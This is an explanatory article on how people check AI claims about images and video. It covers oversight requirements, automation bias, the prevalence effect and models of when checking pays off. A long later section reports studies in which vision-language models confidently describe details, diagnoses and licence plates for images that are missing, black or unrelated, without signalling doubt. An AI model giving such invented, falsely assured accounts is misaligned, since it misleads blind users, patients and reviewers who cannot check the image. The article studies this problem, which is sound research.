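# Human verification of AI claims about images and video

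## What it takes to check an AI's claim about a picture

To verify an AI's claim about an image or video, a person compares the claim with evidence that did not come from the AI, usually the image or video itself. AI systems describe photographs for blind people, mark suspicious spots on medical scans, propose matches between faces and raise alarms over objects in security video. Organisations often expect someone to confirm the output before anyone acts on it. Whether that person can do so depends on the claim and on who is checking.

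Suppose a model is given a photograph of a medicine box and answers "200 mg, twice a day", but the dose on the label is 100 mg. A sighted user holding the box can catch the error if she looks at the label. A blind user holding the same box cannot read the label to check the answer. His sighted daughter, in another city, cannot check it either if he texts her the answer without the photograph. This example is invented, but the error is ordinary. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 20 blind and low-vision people kept a two-week diary of an app built on OpenAI's GPT-4o in late 2024. It gives a confusion of 100 mg with 200 mg as an example of the mistakes found.

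The AI in this example is a vision-language model, which takes images or video together with text and answers in text. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), an introductory book, describes how these models are usually built. Software cuts the image into small square patches. A visual encoder turns each patch into a list of numbers, then adjusts each list based on the other patches. A language model receives these lists along with the question and writes the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At every step, it computes how probable each possible next token is, given the image, the question and the words so far. Anthropic's developer guide, *Vision*, gives the patch size as 28 by 28 pixels, and OpenAI gives 32 by 32 for many of its models. Software often shrinks large images before cutting them into patches. By Anthropic's figures, a photograph 3,840 pixels wide is reduced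 to 2,576 on its newer models and 1,456 on the others, so a digit 20 pixels tall on the label ends up about 13 or 8 pixels tall, well under the height of one patch.

A model's answer does not show which words came from the image. The language model has learned from text which words usually go together, so it can state an expected detail as fluently as one that is in the image. *Believing Is Seeing* (Vankadaru and DuTell, 2026) tested this with pictures that contradict expectation, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder, where a model may answer "parrot". Eleven open models favoured the answer that matched the picture in 64 to 82 percent of such conflicts, and blurring the image lowered the share. The image encoder is not necessarily at fault. *NoLan* (2026) reports that the encoder of an older model, LLaVA-1.5, could detect which objects were present in images that the full model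 got wrong. A stated detail that the image does not support is called a hallucination. For example, a model shown a blurry photograph of a 100 mg box of a drug could plausibly report 200 mg if that is the more common strength.

### Four requirements

A checker needs access to the evidence, the skill to read it, the time to do so, and the authority and willingness to disagree.

Asking a model to explain its answer does not replace access to the picture. *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that answered "noon" when asked the time of day in a photograph, though the right answer was afternoon. Its explanation cited the shadows, the light and a clock on a building, but did not give the time on the clock. Someone with the photograph could look at the clock, but someone with only the text would have to rely on a well-argued explanation from the same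 model that made the error.

Skill matters because few people can interpret many of the pictures that anyone can view. The time spent on a check depends on how much the job allows and how much the checker chooses to use. The checker also needs both the authority to act on a mistake and the willingness to do so. A junior reviewer may see the mistake but have no power to stop the decision, while a senior reviewer may have that power but not want to dispute the output of a system that is usually right.

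Scholars of AI oversight have drawn up a similar list. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) holds that an overseer is effective if and only if they have causal power (they can change the outcome), epistemic access (they know enough about the situation), self-control and fitting intentions (they want to do the job properly). Access and skill both fall under epistemic access here. Time is not listed separately, but a rushed checker will lack epistemic access. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) explains self-control as acting autonomously and staying attentive, which is hard for someone watching security video all night.

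The EU's AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output and "disregard, override or reverse" it, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the Commission's *Article 26* page. Neither provision mentions time to look at the picture, though "support" might include it. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* lists the high-risk rules as starting on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products.

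### Kinds of claim

How much of each requirement a checker needs depends on what the AI has claimed.

Many claims concern a visible detail that anyone with eyesight can confirm, like the dose on the box, but some of these are much harder to check than others. Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering the Verifiability of Multimodal AI Hallucinations*, showed 40 volunteers pictures with short descriptions, some containing one false word, and allowed 15 seconds for each. Of the five people who judged each item, all caught the word "cloudless" under a cloudy sky, but only one caught a boat wrongly described as wooden. The median response on the boat took 2.3 seconds, so most people had accepted the claim quickly rather than run out of time. Five judgments per item is a very small sample, and a boat's material may be hard to tell from a photograph even with more time.

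*More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (Pang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a study with 65 volunteers and a 20-second limit, sorted false claims into 1,114 that people readily caught and 715 that they often missed or took long over. The mix of detail types was much the same in both groups, although the smaller April dataset that the study followed up had leaned towards invented objects being easy to catch and materials hard. Difficulty also differed widely between claims about a single image. A checker therefore can't safely decide from the wording alone which claims deserve a second look.

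Other details are easy to see but cannot be interpreted without training. A patient can see a grey smudge on a chest scan as well as a radiologist can, but cannot tell whether it is a tumour, a scar or a blood vessel seen end-on. General-purpose assistants are not suited to this task either, and Anthropic and OpenAI both warn developers against using their models to interpret CT scans.

Claims that something is absent take more searching to check. A person can confirm that a picture contains a gun by looking at one spot, but has to search the whole picture to confirm that it doesn't. An hour of video at 25 frames a second has 90,000 frames to search. One participant in the diary study asked whether a cheese had any blue mould and got a clear no, but a friend standing nearby looked and found some. Models make the opposite mistake too. In *MissingBench-Verified* (2026), they often reported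 that an essential part of an object was visible after an editor had removed it from the photograph. The hardest absence claims to check are probably the unstated ones. If a system raises an alarm only when it detects a weapon, the lack of an alarm implies that the rest of the footage is clear, but nobody is sent that footage to review.

Finally, the evidence for some claims is not in the picture. People usually can't learn a stranger's name from a photo of their face, and a street scene rarely shows the date. The file's metadata may include the time and place, but neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's models receive it, so any statement they make about when or where someone took a picture is an inference from its visible content or the user's own words. Looking more closely at the image often won't settle the question. *MIC* (2026) describes an AI-generated picture that a fact-checker exposed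 by knowing Nigerian driving rules, and notes that human fact-checkers often need hours to verify such images.

### Counting errors and reliance

An invented set of 100 chest scans can illustrate most of the standard terms. Ten of the scans show a nodule, a small lump in the lung. The prevalence is the share of reviewed cases that contain what is being looked for, here 10 in 100. An AI system marks some of the scans.

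| | Nodule present (10 scans) | No nodule (90 scans) |
|---|---|---|
| AI marks a nodule | 8 correct | 9 false positives |
| AI marks nothing | 2 false negatives | 81 correct |

In an example set of 100 scans, 10 show an abnormality and 90 are normal. The AI finds 8 of the 10 abnormal scans, so its sensitivity, the share of abnormal scans it catches, is 80 percent. It correctly clears 81 of the 90 normal scans, so its specificity, the share of normal scans it clears, is 90 percent. Overall, it is right on 89 scans and wrong on 11. The errors are 2 false negatives, where it missed an abnormality, and 9 false positives, where it reported one that wasn't there.

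A radiologist then reviews the AI's output. She signs off 40 results without studying the scans, and on one other scan she sees nothing wrong but accepts the AI's mark anyway. In these 41 cases she shows deference, which means accepting an AI's claim without checking it or against one's own reading of the evidence. Deference often does no harm, and the AI was right in 36 of these cases. In the other 5 she accepts a wrong claim, which is over-reliance. She checks the remaining 59 scans properly and catches all 6 of the AI's errors there, but she also overrules it 3 times when it was right, which is under-reliance. The final results contain 8 errors, compared with 11 in the AI's output.

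The denominator matters when comparing over-reliance rates across studies. He and colleagues divide by all interactions, which gives 5 percent for this radiologist. Dividing by the AI's wrong claims would give 5 of 11, or 45 percent.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion, or to take the lack of an alert as reassurance, despite contrary evidence. The scan on which she gave way to the AI is one instance. Suppose that one of the results she signed unread also contained a nodule that the AI had not marked and that she would have found working alone. That would make 2 cases in 100. In her record, the second case would look identical to an ordinary miss, so only a comparison with the same or similar readers working without the AI could reveal it.

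### Where checking breaks down

Blind people who use a visual assistant may have the skill, patience and independence to check its claims but no access to anything they could compare them with. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026), on 3D modelling by blind and low-vision makers, notes that the source material, the AI's output or the means of checking it may be inaccessible. For example, a heatmap meant to show which part of an image drove an answer is also an image, so a blind user can't see it. Users can sometimes check a claim by touch or smell, or ask a sighted friend.

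Radiologists have the scan in front of them, years of training and the authority to overrule the software. But they run short of time, which makes them less willing to keep looking once a system that is right nine times in ten has given its answer. The software's claim later reaches other people too. A family doctor who reads only the written report is in much the same position as the daughter, and a patient who opens the scan at home can see it but lacks the skill to interpret it.

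People checking AI claims about surveillance images may lack time or evidence. A guard who receives a gun alert can usually recognise a gun if the frame is clear enough, but may have only seconds to decide. A reviewer checking a face recognition result can take longer. The software compares a probe image, the picture of an unknown person, with stored photographs and returns a candidate list of ranked look-alikes. The reviewer can judge whether two faces resemble each other, but determining whether they belong to the same person may require evidence from outside the photographs, such as an alibi or a travel record. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires two competent people to separately verify a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it, with an exemption for policing, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers the double check disproportionate. If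 both people compare only the same two pictures, they will lack the same outside evidence.

Researchers have studied these failures in different ways. Theoretical work can show when a check is worth doing and when a human reviewer improves on the AI alone, but it needs error rates from other sources. Tests of models provide some of those rates and can show whether wrong descriptions look different from right ones, but they do not involve people trying to catch the errors. Controlled experiments are the best source on how often people accept a wrong claim and what changes that, because the researcher plants the error and so knows the right answer. In medicine, these are usually reader studies, in which clinicians interpret a fixed set of images under different conditions. Participants know they are in a study and may look harder than they would in routine work. Hospital trials put the AI into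 real work and measure whether the clinic finds more disease or finishes reports faster, but they rarely show why a reader agreed with a particular mark the AI made. Interviews and diaries can show how people who cannot see the picture decide what to trust at home, including with their own medicine. Case records of wrongful arrests and false gun alerts can show who looked at what, and when, before a check failed. They cannot give the rate of failure, because successful checks are seldom recorded.

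## Theory: when checking is worth it and when it helps

A check costs time whenever someone makes it, but it pays off only when the claim is wrong. Let *p* be the chance that a claim is wrong, *d* the chance that a check exposes the error, *L* the loss that catching it avoids, and *C* the cost of checking. A person who accepts the claim unchecked expects to lose *pL*. A person who checks pays *C* every time and still suffers the loss when the check fails, an expected *C* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L*. Checking is therefore cheaper when

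*p* × *d* × *L* > *C*

An example with invented numbers shows how the rule works. Suppose an app misreads 5 percent of labels and a second look catches 95 percent of its mistakes. If opening the wrong tin of soup wastes 10 minutes, a check saves an average of 0.05 × 0.95 × 10 minutes, or about half a minute. A sighted user can check the tin in two seconds, so looking is worthwhile. A blind user who has to telephone a friend and hold the tin up to a camera might need 10 minutes, and would do better to open the tin. But if he would give up 50 hours to avoid the harm from a wrong dose of medicine, checking the medicine box is worth more than two hours of his time, so he should make the 10-minute call.

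This user will open some wrong tins, and most studies would count each one as over-reliance. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls this outcome-graded reliance and objects that nobody knows the outcome when deciding. It proposes grading the strategy instead, so that accepting an AI's answer is appropriate if the AI is more likely than the person to be right. By that standard, he is right to accept the AI's answer about the soup.

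Suppose a radiologist has 300 scans that an AI has marked normal, and on average 1 in 1,000 such scans contains something the AI missed. A second look takes two minutes and catches 70 percent of those misses. Rechecking all 300 would take ten hours and turn up a missed finding in about one such batch in five. If the harm to a patient from a late diagnosis is equivalent to losing 1,000 hours, each look is worth 42 minutes, so she should recheck every scan. But if a miss would mean only 20 hours of reviews and complaints for the radiologist, each look is worth less than a minute to her, which is less than the time it takes.

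*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) formally models that gap. In the model, a worker decides whether to hand a task to an AI and how much effort to spend checking the result. With the paper's default values and a worker halfway along its efficiency scale, fixing a detected error is worth 8 units to the worker and almost 19 to the employer, before counting the effort of finding it. Even an unbiased worker who judges the AI correctly may therefore skip checks that the employer would want. Small differences in checking skill can also produce sudden changes in behaviour, because the worker's best choice is usually to hand over everything or nothing. A better AI can lower the quality of some workers' output by making it best for them to delegate without checking.

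### How long to look

Checkers also choose when to stop. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a paper on the time that AI saves, treats checking as a search. The chance of having found an existing error after *V* minutes is 1 − e^(−*V*/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find it. Checking is worthwhile only if the AI's error rate is above κ/(*c* − *R*), where *c* is the time lost when an error gets through and *R* is the time needed to repair one that is caught. If κ is 5 minutes, *c* is 600 and *R* is 10, the threshold is about 0.85 percent.

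Above that threshold, the model implies that a more accurate AI saves checking time but leaves the same share of finished work with an error, until the AI is accurate enough that checking stops. When the AI's error rate falls from 10 percent to 2 percent, the best checking time falls from about 12 minutes to about 4, but 0.85 percent of the finished work contains an error in both cases.

Trusting the AI too much does more harm than trusting it too little. At an error rate of 10 percent, a checker who believes the rate is ten times lower finishes each task about 12 minutes sooner, but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the extra errors are counted as lost time. A checker who overestimates the rate by the same factor loses 7 minutes overall. These figures depend on the assumed search formula, but the prediction that over-trust makes work faster and worse doesn't depend on it. Lijo tested that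 prediction on an AI reviewer checking figures in business briefs, so the test provides no direct evidence about people.

To apply the rule, a user needs an estimate of how often the AI is wrong, which requires checking its answers. Lijo calculates that a user must check 352 answers in a row without finding a mistake to be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 0.85 percent. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates the same difficulty. In its simulation, people learn the truth about an AI only when they verify, and otherwise get a noisier, over-optimistic signal. A blind user who can rarely check mostly gets the over-optimistic signal.

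### Making the check cheaper

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people respond to how much effort checking takes. Across five studies, 731 people worked on mazes with four possible exits, helped by a simulated AI that was generally right 80 percent of the time. Some saw only its suggested exit, while others also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route ran through a wall.

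When people saw only the AI's suggested answer, they accepted more wrong answers on medium mazes than on easy ones. Adding a highlighted route made no notable difference on grids of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25, but it reduced over-reliance on grids of 50 by 50, where following a line was much easier than solving the maze. Explanations that took less effort to check reduced over-reliance more, and so did higher pay for correct answers. People were at least partly choosing when to check. Mazes are a favourable case, though, because the evidence against a wrong answer is visible on the screen.

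Fok and Weld argue that explanations help people decide well only to the extent that they make the AI's answer easier to verify. They list 29 tasks from earlier experiments. In the 5 where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. This was also true in 3 of the other 24, but in those 3 people did just as well with the AI's answer and confidence score and no explanation. Two of the remaining 21 were image-classification tasks in which the explanation was a map of which parts of a picture had influenced the model. Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, after the results had been published.

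A box drawn around a supposed gun is more like the highlighted maze route, but it can only help someone confirm that there is a gun, not rule one out. If the box contains an umbrella, there may still be a gun elsewhere, just as a maze may still have an exit if the highlighted route goes through a wall.

A checker who catches an error still has to find the right answer. In an example from Fok and Weld, two people label pictures from 1,000 categories with an AI that is right 10 percent of the time, and both can always tell whether it is right. The AI's help raises one person's accuracy from 80 to 82 percent and the other's from 50 to 55 percent.

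### Telling cases apart and deciding when to say yes

Evidence in a picture is often ambiguous, and signal detection theory separates two parts of a checker's decision about it. Discriminability, written *d′*, measures how well the checker can tell images with the target from images without it. (Psychologists usually call this sensitivity, which means something else in medicine.) The criterion is how suspicious the checker must be before she says the target is present.

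In a simple model, every scan gives a reader a suspicion score. Normal scans average 0 and scans with a tumour average 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. If she reports a tumour whenever the score is above a criterion of 1, she misses 16 percent of tumours and wrongly flags 16 percent of normal scans. Raising the criterion to 1.5 cuts the false positives to 7 percent but increases the misses to 31 percent. To reduce both, she needs better discriminability. If scans with a tumour averaged 3 instead of 2, a criterion of 1.5 would lead her to miss 7 percent of tumours and wrongly flag 7 percent of normal scans.

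*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, applies this theory to monitoring AI systems. In these terms, a blind user with no access to a picture or other evidence about it has a discriminability of zero. If he becomes more suspicious of the app, he will reject more of its descriptions, but he will reject right and wrong ones at the same rate.

An AI's mark may improve the reader's discriminability by drawing her attention to something she would have overlooked, or it may only lower her criterion at that spot. If the AI marks nothing, she may raise her criterion or stop looking sooner. *Mammography Study* (Hall, 2025) reports an eye-tracking experiment in which 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms. With AI support, they looked at lesions for 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4, but their gaze covered 9.5 percent of the breast instead of 11.1. A combined measure of how well they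 separated cancers from normal cases rose by 4 percent. The narrower search evidently did no overall harm in this experiment, but it could if the AI marked the wrong place.

The wording and timing of the AI's output matter too. In *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024), 152 volunteers without medical training searched mammograms for simulated cancers, aided by AI messages that were right on two thirds of the images. They over-relied on every version of the messages, but missed fewer cancers when the system showed a definite "Cancer Present" alert and otherwise showed nothing. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) found that people missed fewer cancers, with no increase in false alarms, when they searched before seeing the AI's marks.

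### The prevalence effect

People miss more targets when targets are rare. The vision scientist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues first showed this in visual search. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts that their searchers missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one and 30 percent when only 1 percent did, even though they could look for as long as they liked. One leading explanation is that rarity makes people want more evidence before saying a target is present and also makes them give up sooner.

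*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Low prevalence shifted the criterion by 1.8 standard deviations on average, a very large effect, but did not reliably change discriminability. The shift was larger when experimenters told people after every image whether they had been right. Few workplaces give such feedback, so some laboratory studies may exaggerate the effect. Smaller studies also reported larger shifts, which may mean that weak results went unpublished.

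The best evidence from real work comes from Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists. Even with these additions, only about 1 percent of cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12 percent. All six found 7 of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. The higher share of cancers may not explain the whole gap, because the settings differed in other ways, including that the laboratory readers knew they were in a study.

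In North American screening, three or four women in every 1,000 have breast cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. Take a slightly higher prevalence of 0.5 percent, or 50 cancers in 10,000 mammograms, and an AI with 80 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity:

- It marks 40 of the cancers and 995 of the 9,950 healthy cases. About 1 mark in 26 is a cancer.
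- It leaves 8,965 cases unmarked, including 10 cancers, or about 1 in 900.

At a prevalence of 10 percent, the same AI would be right on almost half of its marks. At 0.5 percent, a reader sees about 25 false alarms for each correctly marked cancer, so she learns to dismiss marks. If she also rereads 50 unmarked cases a day, she will come across a cancer that the AI missed about once every 18 working days. Her rereading would leave about one of the AI's ten misses undetected if she overlooks 12 percent of cancers, as in the laboratory, and three if she overlooks 30 percent, as in the clinic.

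Cancer remains rare even after AI removes the easy cases. Wolfe, whom Hall quotes, calculates that removing half the cases would raise the prevalence of cancer from 0.4 percent to only 0.8 percent in the rest.

### Two checks on the same image

The count of one or three remaining cancers is right only if the reader finds the cancers the AI missed as often as any others. But a cancer hidden behind dense tissue may be hard for both the reader and the AI to see.

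If the AI and the reader each miss 20 percent of cancers, and their errors are independent, they both miss the same cancer in 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent, of cases. If their errors have a correlation of *r*, that share is 0.04 + 0.16*r*. At a correlation of 0.5 it is 12 percent, three times as high. The table applies this to the 10,000 mammograms, assuming that the AI and the reader each also wrongly flag 10 percent of healthy cases.

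| Who must flag a case for the clinic to recall the woman | Cancers missed, independent errors | Cancers missed, correlation 0.5 | False recalls, independent errors | False recalls, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 10 | 10 | 995 | 995 |
| Either AI or reader | 2 | 6 | 1,890 | 1,443 |
| Both AI and reader | 18 | 14 | 100 | 547 |

A second check can increase the number of missed cancers if the clinic acts only when both checks flag a case. The same rule applies when a person confirms the AI's alerts but never sees the cases it left unmarked.

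Difficult images can cause correlated errors, and so can seeing the AI's answer first, because the reader may follow it. If she always does, her errors match the AI's and her check adds nothing. In an experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), professional radiologists treated the AI's prediction and their own information as independent, so they could count the same evidence twice. They also gave the AI's prediction too little weight. On average, AI predictions did not improve their performance, but contextual information did.

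### When a person and a machine do better together

*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) measured how much the errors of people and image classifiers overlap. The researchers added four levels of noise to 1,200 photographs and asked 145 people to sort them into 16 categories, such as bear, boat and oven, and to rate their confidence. Five classifiers did the same task. The researchers then used a statistical model to combine the answers of two people, two classifiers, or a person and a classifier.

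The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a machine, compared with about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two machines. In the paper's model, pairing two equally able classifiers with correlation *r* multiplies their discriminability by √(2/(1 + *r*)), a gain of about 20 percent at a correlation of 0.4 and 8 percent at 0.7. This suggests that a second AI is a weaker check than a person of similar ability, although these were older classifiers, and the correlation between people and today's vision-language models may be different.

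The partners also need to be fairly well matched. Steyvers and colleagues' formula, with the correlations they use for their prediction, implies that the weaker partner needs roughly 70 to 80 percent of the stronger one's discriminability for the mixed pair to beat both two people and two machines. A person within that range can improve on a better machine. Confidence ratings also helped, because they indicated whose answer to prefer when the two disagreed. On the noisiest images, the full model was right 75 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for a version without confidence ratings or corrections for each side's typical mistakes.

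Participants in that study did not see a machine's answer or have to decide whether to overrule it. In most real settings someone does, and the results are worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, nearly all of which left the final decision to a person. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23. The combination beat both by 0.46 when the person was better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

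In one of those experiments, people scored 81 percent at classifying birds and the AI scored 73, but together they reached 90. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 percent and the AI 73, and together they scored 69, less than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. Results varied greatly between experiments, and the analysis covered only tasks that a person could also do alone, so it excludes cases such as a blind user asking about a photograph.

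These findings support the argument for removing the human check when the AI performs better than the human. In the Radiological Society of North America's article *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol call for AI and radiologists to have separate roles. Rajpurkar describes the field as "stuck between distrust and dependence". Agarwal and colleagues similarly conclude in the 2023 version of their paper that, unless radiologists' mistakes in using AI can be corrected, the best design assigns cases to either a human or the AI, and rarely to a human with AI help.

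Defenders of human checking can cite the bird example, the low overlap that Steyvers and colleagues measured, and the contextual information that helped Agarwal's radiologists. They can also object that average accuracy counts all errors equally, even though some do far more harm than others.

Much of the disagreement comes down to how often the reviewer rejects claims the AI got right. Suppose a reviewer corrects 60 percent of an AI's wrong claims and wrongly rejects 5 percent of its right ones. If the AI is right on 90 claims in 100, she fixes 6 errors and adds 4.5, a small net gain. If a new version is right on 98 in 100, she fixes 1.2 errors and adds 4.9, which lowers accuracy. Operators have lowered accuracy in this way in face-matching experiments. To break even, she could wrongly reject only about 1.2 percent of the right claims. But if accepting a wrong claim does five times as much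 harm as rejecting a right one, she prevents 6 units of harm and causes 4.9, so her check is still worth having.

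## Tests of models: how wrong descriptions look

A reviewer who can't see the image has to judge from the text which of an AI's claims to correct and which to accept. To find out whether the text reveals errors, researchers test models on images whose contents they already know, or on questions that can't be answered because the image is missing.

### Answers without an image

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about images without including the images. The 200 questions, in 20 categories, included what type of fracture is visible in a chest X-ray. The right response is to point out that there is no image. Instead, more than 60 percent of the time on average, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and their variants described visual details without expressing doubt. The researchers call this a mirage. GPT-5 graded the responses, counting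 each one as a mirage unless it mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty.

The invented answers read like ordinary descriptions. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas licence plate number, BYR 3342, and a count of exactly 98 people in a crowd. GPT-5 described a normal chest X-ray in the standard format of a radiology report. Nothing in these texts would alert a reader, though comparing them with a second model's answers sometimes would. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle.

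Real users could run into this whenever an upload fails or software drops the image. The researchers mostly used the developer interface, and they noticed that consumer chat apps pointed out the missing image more often. But when they added "Number of attachments: 1" to the question, the apps answered as if an image were attached about as often as models did in the developer interface. Telling models to base their statements on the visual evidence also made the problem worse, raising the rate for most of them to between 90 and 100 percent.

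The researchers told Gemini 3 Pro that one image was attached when none was, and asked it to diagnose a chest X-ray, brain MRI, heart tracing, pathology slide and skin photograph, 200 times each. "Normal" was among the most common single results, but diseases together outnumbered it, including melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. An invented melanoma would at least send most patients to a doctor, who would look at the skin. GPT-5's invented normal X-ray is probably more dangerous for someone who has only the text, because it gives them no reason to check.

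### What a benchmark score measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with known answers, and developers cite benchmark scores as evidence that a model can interpret images. Asadi and colleagues ran four models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) on six well-known benchmarks, with and without the images, and divided each score without images by the score with them. On MicroVQA, a set of questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 got 61.5 percent right with the images and about 43.8 percent without them, a ratio of 71 percent. The average ratio for each model was between 70 and 80 percent.

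Random guessing accounts for part of this. One of the six benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes/no questions here, so guessing would get half of them right. If a model scored 70 percent with the images, guessing alone would produce a ratio of 71 percent. Guessing can't explain the MicroVQA result, though, because it would score only 20 percent on those questions, which have five options.

The models were evidently picking up clues from the wording. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks tested. Benchmark designers often use this kind of instruction to find and discard questions that a model can answer without the image, so they may be missing many of them.

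To test how well a model could do from wording alone, the researchers trained a small language model, with 3 billion parameters and no ability to process images, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions from the same benchmark, it beat every leading vision-language model they compared it with, and it beat the average radiologist by more than 10 percent. Some of its explanations were indistinguishable from the reference ones. The comparison favoured the small model because it had been trained on the benchmark's style of question, but if a model can score this well without images, the benchmark is poor evidence that any model can read an X-ray.

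Discarding the guessable questions is only a partial remedy. Asadi and colleagues removed every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image, which eliminated about three quarters of each benchmark. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4 percent on the remaining MicroVQA questions, which is below chance. The low score partly reflects the selection, because the filter keeps only questions that the models got wrong when guessing from the text. The researchers treat these scores as relative.

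None of this establishes that models ignore the images they do receive. GPT-5.1 scored almost 18 points higher on MicroVQA with the images than without them, and Asadi and colleagues expressly do not claim that models never use images. It is harder to tell whether a model used the image for any single answer. *Mirage Probes* (2026) notes that the output alone doesn't show this, and compares the answers with and without the image as a proxy. Even that comparison is ambiguous, because a model that answers "yellow" to a question about a banana both times may or may not have used the image when it had it.

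### Blank, mismatched and blurred images

Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, asked nine models that anyone can download 1,000 questions about everyday photographs, but showed them a completely black image with each question. They also tried an unrelated photograph that contained none of the objects in the question. For some of these models, the table gives the percentage of cases in which the model invented an answer for the black image or reported objects that were not in the unrelated photograph.

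| Model | Black image | Unrelated photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 1 | 14 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 40 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 46 | 15 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 46 | 38 |
| Pixtral-12B | 91 | 54 |
| Molmo2-4B | 99 | 37 |

The Qwen3-VL models almost never invented content for black images, whereas the previous Qwen generation did so in more than 40 percent of cases. Hong and Quan suspect that a change in the later stages of training caused the improvement, but they cannot separate its effect from that of other changes. Model size did not predict how often models invented answers. A Llama model with 90 billion parameters did so 76 percent of the time, much more often than the 11-billion-parameter version. The Qwen improvement also seems to be specific to blank images, since the Qwen3-VL models did about as badly as their predecessors when given an unrelated photograph.

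Two people with no part in the research then read a sample of 150 responses to black images. In 25 of them, the black image had clearly shifted the probabilities inside the model, including the probability of stating that the image was blank, yet the model gave an invented answer anyway. Twenty of the 25, or 80 percent, contained no hint that anything was wrong. That is a small sample of one kind of failure, but in another group of about 48, where the black image had barely changed those probabilities, the readers found no hints at all. (Earlier versions of the paper mistook many refusals for inventions. They put the first kind of failure at 76 percent of all cases, and the corrected figure is 28.)

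Although the answers gave no warning, a simple classifier that read the models' internal numbers could tell black images from real ones at least 99 percent of the time in all nine models. A developer with access to those numbers might therefore build an alarm, but a user who sees only the answer has no such signal.

Newer commercial models do poorly on a similar test. For *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) assembled 19,004 pairs of questions and images, mostly from medicine, documents and academic subjects. A quarter had the right image, a quarter had a different image from the same field, a quarter had one from another field and a quarter had a black one. Of the pairs with a wrong or black image, Claude Opus 4.8 answered 76 percent without expressing uncertainty, Kimi-K3 92 percent and GPT-5.4 97 percent. The paper reports lower rates because it divides failures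 by all the pairs, including those with the right image, so its rates cannot exceed 75 percent. The basic prompt did not ask for an explanation, so the models had little occasion to mention a problem. The model versions are also uncertain, because another table in the paper lists Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 instead.

Rates from one such test are a poor guide to rates on another. Miah and colleagues' figures imply that Qwen2.5-VL-72B answered at least 94 percent of their black images without expressing doubt, whereas Hong and Quan found that it invented answers for 40 percent of theirs. The questions, prompts and grading all differed.

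A cautious user might ask the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. Miah and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Given one matched and one mismatched pair, a user relying on disagreement among 11 answers would pick out the mismatched one about 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Comparing the answers to reworded questions would identify it 55 percent of the time. A model that answers from the wording of a question can give the same unsupported answer every time.

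Black images are an extreme case, and medical images more often lose detail gradually. In *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, Hao and Floresca (2026) took images that Google's medical model MedGemma had classified correctly and confidently, then blurred them or added noise step by step. MedGemma could answer "I don't know". But at the point where its confident correct answers were no more common than if it had always chosen the same option, it still committed to an answer in 16 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the type of image and the damage. Some of those answers were right. Hao and Floresca had planned to follow three models, but the other two gave too few confident correct answers on clear images to be worth tracking.

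### Ordinary photographs

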